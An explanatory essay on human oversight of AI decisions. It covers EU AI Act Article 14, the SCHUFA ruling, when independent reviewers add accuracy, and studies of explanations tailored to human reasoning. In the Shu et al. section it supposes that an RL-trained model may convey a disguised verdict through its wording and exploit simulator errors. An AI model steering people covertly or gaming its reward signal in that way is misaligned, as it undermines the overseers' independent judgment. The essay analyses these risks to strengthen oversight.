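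To override an AI's output, an overseer needs some view of the case. Article 14 mostly assumes that they have one. It doesn't require overseers to judge a case before seeing the AI's answer, and being aware of automation bias doesn't make them free of it. Article 14 comes closest to requiring separate judgment for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must separately verify a match from these systems before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions in policing and border control. But both people start from the machine's match, so their judgments are separate from each other's but not from the AI's.

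A blended explanation is also hard to reconcile with the requirement that overseers can interpret the output correctly, because it can lead them to mistake their own weights for the AI's. No court has ruled on this, and a provider might argue that the prediction itself was accurate.

The EU Court of Justice dealt with the related question of who really decides in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 (case C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A woman who had been refused a loan asked it how her score worked. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing when they seriously affect someone. SCHUFA argued that it made no decisions, because it only supplied a score and the lender decided whether to grant the loan.

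The Court disagreed. It held that where a lender "draws strongly" on the score, producing the score already counts as the automated decision, even if a person takes the final step. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused consumer loans in almost all cases where the score was insufficient. If only the bank's final step counted, the Court reasoned, applicants would lose their protection, because the bank couldn't explain the score and the agency could say it hadn't decided anything.

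The judgment sets no percentage at which following a score becomes drawing strongly on it, and a high agreement rate can't settle whether a lender does so. The AI and the independent reviewer in the first example agree in 64% of cases without either influencing the other. Measuring how much a lender defers requires knowing what its staff would have decided without the score. The human-only group in the proposal experiment provided that comparison for GPT-4. The case also concerned a score from an outside agency, and it is less clear how the reasoning applies to a tool a bank builds for itself. But if a bank used tailored explanations to bring its loan officers into line with a score, it would be harder to identify their part in the decision.

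### When a separate check is worth its cost

A strong objection is that the independent reviewer in the first example makes twice as many mistakes as the AI, and patients and applicants gain nothing from those mistakes being the reviewer's own. A person who overrides a better AI to stay independent makes worse decisions, and should have a better reason for doing so than pride.

But a reviewer can form an independent opinion without making the final decision. Suppose the organisation sends every disagreement between the reviewer and the AI to a panel that gets 95% of such cases right. If the reviewer judges every case independently, 36 in 100 go to the panel and the final accuracy is 93.7%. If the reviewer adopts the AI's answer in 60% of cases, only 14.4 in 100 go to the panel and the final accuracy is 88.5%. The independent reviewer is less accurate than the one who often adopts the AI's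 answer, but the final decisions are more accurate because more of the AI's mistakes reach the panel.

Whether this helps depends on how often the AI is right *when the two disagree*. If the AI's accuracy is $p$, the reviewer's is $h$ and their errors are unrelated, that share is

$$\frac{p(1-h)}{p(1-h) + (1-p)h} .$$

The panel improves accuracy only if it is right more often than the AI on the disputed cases. In the example, the AI is right on 71% of them, which a good panel can easily beat. If the AI were right 99% of the time overall, it would be right on almost 98% of the disputed cases. The same panel would then lower accuracy from 99% to about 98.2%, and it would have to review nearly a third of all cases. With an AI that good, the check needs a better reviewer. A reviewer who was right 95% of the time would send the panel only 6 cases in 100, and the final accuracy would be 99.7%.

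Skill matters in practice too. Zewe (2026), in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that non-experts diagnosing skin cancer deferred to an AI even when it was wrong, while clinicians were more likely to catch its errors. A hospital that wants a separate check from people who can't read the image is paying for a signature. (The proposal experiment is a warning against relying on expertise alone, since experts there followed subjective rationales about as much as everyone else.)

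Finding skilled reviewers is easier than getting them to make an effort. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that motivating people to oversee an AI can become harder and more expensive as the AI becomes more reliable, since modern systems fail rarely but unpredictably. A reviewer who approves everything from the 99% reliable AI without reading it will look careless in about one case in a hundred. Paying them enough to read the other 99 properly may cost more than the error does.

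A separate human check is worth having when a mistake would be serious or hard to undo, when the reviewer knows something the AI doesn't, and when somebody has the time and competence to resolve disagreements. It makes little sense for minor, reversible decisions on which the AI is far better than any available reviewer. But it may still be worthwhile if the AI makes many such decisions. A human error usually affects one case, while a fault in an AI repeats in every similar case until somebody notices, so the first person to catch it may prevent thousands of errors.

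To detect failures in the AI, the organisation can have competent people judge a random sample of cases without seeing the AI's answers, and let the AI decide the rest where the law allows. If the AI starts to fail on some group of people, the reviewers will disagree with it more often. That increase would take longer to appear if the reviewers had already seen the AI's answers, with explanations tailored to their own reasons.

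## Aiming explanations at correct decisions

Designers who know how people make decisions can use that knowledge for purposes other than raising agreement with the AI. Researchers have used it to train a language model to write explanations that lead people to the right answer, and to write explanations that address a mistake people are likely to make. Others want to build AI that reasons the way its users do.

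### Training on correct human decisions

In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu and colleagues asked people to judge whether short posts came from a person or an AI. The human posts came from Reddit and predated ChatGPT's release in November 2022. GPT-5.4 summarized each one, then wrote a new post of similar length from the summary. This produced 4,520 posts, each known to be written by a person or an AI.

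Next to each post, participants saw a few hints, such as "Look for informal emotive language like 'pumped' and 'nervous'." The hints pointed to evidence without giving a verdict. Shu and colleagues chose this format because people who see an AI's verdict tend to move towards it, whereas a hint prompts them to check the post again. Because the hints don't explain a stated prediction, they can't be faithful or unfaithful in the way that LIME and SHAP scores can.

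To collect human decisions, the researchers first had three language models write hints for 2,712 of the posts. Over four months, 2,452 unpaid volunteers used these hints to make 21,263 decisions. The volunteers were right 51.3% of the time, hardly better than guessing. They recognized 61.2% of the human posts but only 41.2% of the AI ones, perhaps because the hints were often about informal, human-sounding language, regardless of who had written the post.

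Shu and colleagues then trained a simulator of human decisions, a response model like those others had used to steer people towards a target. It predicts how likely a person is to answer "AI" given a post and its hints. An existing language model, Qwen 3.6, turns the post and hints into a list of 5,120 numbers. Five small neural networks each convert the list into a probability, and the simulator averages the five. It predicted individual decisions on new posts with 71.0% accuracy, compared with 60.8% for a version given only the posts, so the hints clearly influenced what people decided.

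The researchers compare the 71.0% with a ceiling of 72.9%, the score from predicting the majority answer to each combination of post and hints. That ceiling is too high, because each combination had only about four decisions. Even if everyone had decided by coin toss, predicting the majority of four answers would have matched about 69% of them. The true limit for new decisions must be some way below 72.9%, which makes 71.0% surprisingly good.

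The simulator supplies the reward for training. Write $x$ for the post, $e$ for the hints, $y$ for the true author, and $S(a \mid x, e)$ for the simulator's probability that a person gives answer $a$. The reward is

$$r = \max\{\,1 + \log S(a = y \mid x, e),\; -5\,\}.$$

A reward for agreement would need only one change, from the true answer $y$ to the AI's own prediction $\hat{y}$:

$$r_{\text{agree}} = \max\{\,1 + \log S(a = \hat{y} \mid x, e),\; -5\,\}.$$

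The logarithm puts most weight on hints that mislead people badly. If the predicted chance of a correct decision rises from 10% to 50%, the reward rises from −1.30 to 0.31, but a further rise to 90% increases the reward only to 0.89. The floor of −5 limits the influence of extreme predictions. Shu and colleagues haven't compared this reward with a simpler one that uses the predicted chance itself.

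In the last step, *reinforcement learning*, a copy of Qwen writes eight sets of hints for a post, and the simulator scores each set. The training algorithm then adjusts the copy so that it is more likely to write hints like the above-average ones. Small penalties discourage long hints and keep the copy from drifting too far from the original Qwen. The process repeats over about 1,130 posts that were not used to train the simulator.

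Training uses the true answer only to compute the reward, never as input to the model, so the finished system can write hints for posts whose author is unknown. But training requires many cases with known answers, which are hard to get for some of the decisions discussed so far. Researchers must wait two years to learn whether a defendant reoffended, and a lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the loan.

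### What the trained hints achieved

To test the result, the researchers randomly assigned each of 693 new participants one of four kinds of hints. The hints came from versions of Qwen that differed in what the researchers had rewarded during training. The participants made 7,455 decisions about 678 new posts.

| What training rewarded | People | Accuracy | On human posts | On AI posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
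| Correct decisions by simulated people | 230 | 63.7% | 66.6% | 60.7% |
| Correct decisions by a simulated language model | 136 | 55.1% | 61.8% | 48.2% |
| Correct verdicts by Qwen itself | 119 | 54.6% | 61.0% | 48.1% |
| Hints that a language model preferred | 208 | 51.0% | 57.6% | 44.3% |

These are statistical estimates that account for differences between participants and between posts. The highest figure has a 95% confidence interval of 60.4% to 66.8% and is significantly higher than each of the others (p ≤ .001). This is good evidence that hints trained on human decisions help people more than hints trained on the alternatives.

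The rise from 51.3% to 63.7% is weaker evidence because the two figures come from different people judging different posts in separate phases. The experiment also had no group that judged the posts without hints, so the other three kinds of hints may have had no effect or even done harm. If so, beating them by 9 points means less than it seems.

For the second row of the table, Shu and colleagues had Qwen take the participants' place and make 21,263 decisions of its own. It was right 76.4% of the time, far more often than the real participants, and a simulator trained on its decisions could predict them very accurately. Hints trained with that simulator still did little for people, so replacing participants with a language model to save money may not work. The researchers suggest that a language model can already recognize AI writing, so its decisions contain little information about which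 hints a person needs.

### Hints that give the answer away

The hints don't include a verdict, but their wording can imply one. One AI-written post contained the phrase "pumped but pretty nervous too". Calling this a neatly balanced emotional contrast suggests that an AI wrote the post, while calling it informal and emotive suggests that a person did. In the first phase, participants recognized 65.3% of AI posts when the hints used vocabulary associated with AI, and 37.3% when the hints focused on human traits.

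The trained model's hints use this kind of wording. Its hint for an AI-written post about a student project was to look for "carefully balanced disclaimers" and "smooth, progressively structured sentences". The hint for a real post by an unemployed graduate mentioned "grammatical awkwardness". A participant could probably guess both answers from the hints without reading either post.

The model may therefore have learned to work out the author for itself and convey its conclusion through its choice of adjectives. It could have been good at this, since the version of Qwen that the researchers rewarded for its own verdicts reached 85.7% accuracy. Suppose the trained hints imply the right answer equally often, and people follow the implied answer 70% of the time, whether it is right or wrong. Their accuracy would be

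$$0.857 \times 0.7 + 0.143 \times 0.3 = 0.643,$$

or 64.3%, very close to what the experiment found. So the result is compatible with participants who checked nothing and partly followed a disguised verdict. If that is what happened, people would do better to see the verdict and follow it every time, which would make them right 86% of the time instead of 64%.

Researchers could find out fairly simply by showing a separate group the hints without the posts and asking which answer the hints suggest. They could then check how often the original participants followed that suggestion when it was right and when it was wrong. Participants who used the hints to examine the posts would follow the right suggestions much more often than the wrong ones.

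Training can also exploit errors in the simulator. Hints can score highly because they help people or because the simulator's estimate is too high, and the algorithm doesn't distinguish between the two. Suppose eight sets of hints would each lead 60% of people to the right answer, and the simulator's estimates are typically off by 10 percentage points in either direction. The highest of the eight estimates will be about 74% on average. Training will then reinforce whatever caused the overestimate. After many rounds, the model may use wording that no participant in the first phase saw, where the simulator's predictions are least reliable.

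Averaging five networks and penalizing drift reduce this risk, but the networks all learned from the same decisions and can share the same errors. The experiment with real people matters most here because it showed that at least some of the predicted improvement was real. A company that skipped that experiment and reported the simulator's predictions could be badly wrong without knowing it. Even a good simulator would need fresh data as AI writing changed and people got used to the hints.

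The simulator also has no information about who is reading. It predicts what a typical visitor to the researchers' website would decide, so everyone who reads a given post gets hints meant for the same average person.

### Addressing a likely mistake

Someone who asks why an AI recommended one treatment often means "why that one and not the one I had in mind?" A *contrastive explanation* answers this question by comparing the AI's choice with an alternative. Most software that produces such explanations uses the AI's second-ranked option as the alternative. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) instead used the wrong answer people were most likely to give.

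Their participants chose the best of seven exercises for each of several fictional people. One was Natalie, a 62-year-old retiree who isn't very active, wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and enjoys indoor and group activities. The AI recommended pilates. A second model, trained on the choices of people who had no help, predicted that many people would choose resistance training.

A third component finds the considerations on which the two exercises differ. Write $w_c$ for the weight the AI gives to consideration $c$, and $g_c$ for how well an exercise suits the person in that respect. Then

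$$\Delta_c = w_c\,\big[g_c(\text{recommended}) - g_c(\text{alternative})\big].$$

A positive $\Delta_c$ favours the AI's recommendation and a negative one favours the alternative. With invented numbers for Natalie:

| Consideration | Weight | Pilates | Resistance training | $\Delta_c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builds muscle | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | −1 |
| Improves flexibility | 3 | 1 | 0 | +3 |
| Suits her preferred setting | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

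Finally, the language model GPT-4 turns these differences into a short text. The text says that resistance training may build muscle better, but then explains why pilates does more for flexibility. It doesn't mention the setting because both exercises suit Natalie equally well in that respect. An ordinary explanation would list everything in favour of pilates, including what the participant already knew.

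The weights in this calculation are the AI's own. Knowledge of how people decide determines which alternative to discuss, but doesn't change the account of the AI's reasons. An explanation can therefore be tailored to the reader's thinking and still describe the AI's reasoning accurately, which was not possible with the blended explanations in Yang, Kagawa and Baba's experiment. Readers can also see the adjustment, because the screen labels resistance training as the choice of "many people".

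### Better decisions after the AI has gone

Buçinca and colleagues tested whether people would make better decisions on their own after using the AI. Each participant chose five exercises alone, 14 with whatever help their group received, and then five more alone. The researchers analysed data from 628 people in five groups. They set the AI to be right on ten of the 14 middle cases, using weights they had learned from an expert in exercise science.

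| Help with the middle cases | Correct afterwards, alone | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | – |
| Ordinary explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with a random exercise | 41% | 54% |
| Contrast with the participant's own first answer | 43% | 59% |
| Contrast with a predicted mistake | 47% | 58% |

The scores in the middle column are adjusted for how well people did on the first five cases. People who had seen contrasts with a predicted mistake later did significantly better on their own than people who had seen ordinary explanations (p = .02). The difference was 8 percentage points, or 0.4 of a case out of five. This is modest, but it came from only 14 examples. Nobody tested whether it lasted beyond the session.

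Contrasts brought no such advantage while people had the AI's help. People who saw a predicted mistake were right 56% of the time, and those who saw ordinary explanations were right 58% of the time, which was not a significant difference. Both groups did better than people without AI, who were right about 30% of the time, but worse than the AI itself, which was right 71% of the time. The two groups over-relied on the AI to the same degree. A company that measured only decisions made with the AI would conclude that contrasts were useless, even though they had made its staff better at judging cases alone and so potentially better at checking the AI.

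The test of over-reliance was unusually hard. When the AI was wrong, the researchers had it recommend the mistake that people were most likely to make and contrast it with an even less suitable exercise, so neither option on the screen was correct. Across all the groups with AI, people found the right answer in only 14% of these cases, compared with 29% for people without AI. A contrast with the correct answer might have helped, but software that could reliably identify the correct answer would have recommended it in the first place.

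Predicting the mistake may not have been what mattered. Contrasts with a random exercise did almost as well, and the 6-point gap between the groups was only marginally significant (p = .09). Perhaps comparing any two options makes people think about what distinguishes them. Buçinca and colleagues point out that even a random exercise was usually a sensible option for the person described, so it may often have matched what a participant had in mind. A random alternative among medical treatments, however, could be absurd.

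The prediction was also crude. The researchers trained the model of human choices on 100 decisions by 20 people. Given two exercises, it predicted which one a new person would prefer with 69% accuracy. It represents an average person, as Shu and colleagues' simulator does. Buçinca and colleagues expect models of individuals to work better, since people's choices varied a lot, but they haven't tested this.

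A system could also ask people what they would choose instead of predicting it. The later score of the group that answered first wasn't significantly different from that of the group shown predicted mistakes. But the participants who answered first felt less competent and less free in their choices than people who saw a predicted mistake before answering. A message that begins with your own answer and explains why another is better may feel like a correction, whereas one about what "many people" would choose doesn't require you to reveal your mistake.

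The researchers removed participants who were right less than 20% of the time or chose the same exercise in more than half of the study, but only from the groups with AI. This may exaggerate the difference between those groups and the one without AI, though it affects the comparison between kinds of explanation less. The benefit varied between people. With predicted mistakes, those who scored high on a questionnaire about openness to opposing views were right 52% of the time afterwards, compared with 42% for those who scored low.

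Explanations that teach well can also teach something false. In this experiment, the reasons were true facts about exercise even when the recommendation was poor. If a medical AI had the facts wrong, a clear contrast could leave a doctor with a false belief that outlasted the decision. Buçinca and colleagues recommend showing contrasts only when the AI is confident, which helps if its confidence reliably reflects its accuracy. The method also suits tasks with several options better than yes-or-no questions, which have only one alternative and so leave nothing to predict.

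### Making the AI itself reason like its users

Neither method changes how the AI reaches its answers. In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should sometimes change that too. They call for *cognitively aligned* AI, which reasons the way its user would if they had enough time and information, and reports that reasoning faithfully.

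This differs from tailoring an explanation because the prediction can change. In the earlier example of the married clerical worker, full blending displayed the participant's weights beside a prediction they contradicted. A cognitively aligned AI would use those weights to make its prediction, and would answer "under $50,000". The explanation would then be true, and the AI and the person would agree because the AI's prediction had changed to match the person's. Whether the AI became more accurate would depend on whose weights were better.

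Keswani and colleagues surveyed 150 people in the United States about three equally accurate kinds of AI. One couldn't explain how it reached its decisions, one explained a process that could feel foreign, and one explained a process designed to mirror how "a thoughtful, informed person" would approach the problem. 86.6% of respondents said they could imagine preferring the last kind in some situation. A statistically significant majority preferred it for five of 16 specific uses, including advice on moral dilemmas, decisions about bail, and choosing military targets. For predicting the weather and scheduling meetings, people tended to prefer the AI that couldn't explain itself or to have no preference.

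The wording favours the AI that resembles a person. Few people would choose "foreign" over "thoughtful" and "informed", and those words describe good reasoning in general more than the participant's own reasoning. The survey also asked more directly about an AI that decides as the participant would with enough time and information. For self-driving cars and kidney transplants, over a quarter of participants called this essential and another quarter called it very desirable. On a scale from 0 to 5, people rated it 0.37 points more important in high-stakes situations than in low-stakes ones. But the importance of clear explanations rose by 0.80 points, and that of correcting the person's own biases by 0.76.

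Assuming equal accuracy is a fair way for the survey to isolate a preference, but in practice a designer may have to give up some accuracy to make an AI reason like its users. The survey doesn't measure how much accuracy people would be willing to lose. Keswani and colleagues reply that there is no principled reason why such an AI must be less accurate, and that early attempts haven't always shown a loss.

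Building one would be difficult. Developers would first have to find out how a person reasons, which common models of human choices may get wrong. Many of these models add up weighted features, but when researchers interviewed people about who should receive a kidney, many described rules with thresholds, such as treating patients differently above a certain age. A weighted sum can reproduce many of those choices without matching the reasoning behind them. Developers would then have to ensure that the AI's account of its own reasoning is true. Keswani and colleagues favour simpler models that people can inspect and edit. They doubt that today's language models can give a true account, because the reasoning these models write out often doesn't match the computation that produced the answer.

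People's stated reasons may also conflict with their choices. In one example from the paper, a hiring manager says that educational diversity matters but keeps choosing graduates of elite universities. Keswani and colleagues suggest showing the manager the conflict and asking whether the model or the decisions should change. This would prevent the AI from learning, unnoticed, a bias that the manager would reject. It might be useful even if nobody built the AI.

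### Easier to check, or wrong in the same places

Shared reasoning should make an AI's mistakes easier to spot, because people can follow each step. Keswani and colleagues find this plausible but acknowledge that nobody has directly tested whether people understand familiar reasoning better. Most of the evidence they cite concerns trust. For example, Chanda and colleagues found that the more an AI's explanations overlapped with dermatologists' own, the more the dermatologists trusted it. Greater trust doesn't show that the dermatologists could tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones.

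The opposite worry is that the AI will share its user's blind spots. Keswani and colleagues accept that an AI with a different approach can catch errors that people miss. Which effect is larger depends on the kind of mistake. A *slip* is an error in applying the reasoning, such as misreading a date, and a *flaw* is an error in the reasoning itself. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of slips by an AI that reasons as they do, but only 10% of its flaws, because they would have made the same mistakes. With an AI whose reasoning is unfamiliar, they catch 40% of both.

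| The AI's 15 errors | Caught with shared reasoning | Caught with unfamiliar reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 10 slips and 5 flaws | 8.5 | 6 |
| 3 slips and 12 flaws | 3.6 | 6 |

With these invented rates, shared reasoning is better if more than about 43% of the errors are slips. Software rarely gets tired or distracted, so flaws might outnumber slips, although language models sometimes misread a case or invent a fact.

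In the exercise study, Buçinca and colleagues tested their model of ordinary people's choices on 50 new characters. It picked the same exercise as the expert model 60% of the time, while the people it had learned from averaged 30%. A system that reasons like its users can therefore be much more accurate than they are, because it applies the same weights every time and individual mistakes tend to cancel out. But in the other 40% of cases, it reproduced errors that many people shared, which a reviewer from the same group would be more likely than usual to approve.

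(The model combined 20 people. A model of one person would remove their inconsistency but keep their peculiar beliefs, so it might gain less.)

The condition "with sufficient time and information" is meant to deal with blind spots, since better-informed users would presumably drop some of their errors. But someone has to decide what a user would conclude if better informed. If developers decide, the AI will reason partly as they do, while leaving it to the user preserves the errors the user can't see. More than half of the survey's participants wanted an AI that corrects their systematic errors. Such an AI would at some point have to disagree with them and give a reason they hadn't thought of.

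The proposal is more convincing for questions of value. Facts alone can't settle whether a younger patient should get a kidney before one who has waited longer, and a hospital administrator who delegates that choice may reasonably want the AI to apply the hospital's principles. Participants who ranked AI systems for this task were told to assume that accuracy meant matching the decisions they would make themselves. That definition makes sense for setting priorities between patients but not for predicting which patient will survive the operation, because an AI that shares the administrator's mistaken beliefs will make the same wrong predictions.
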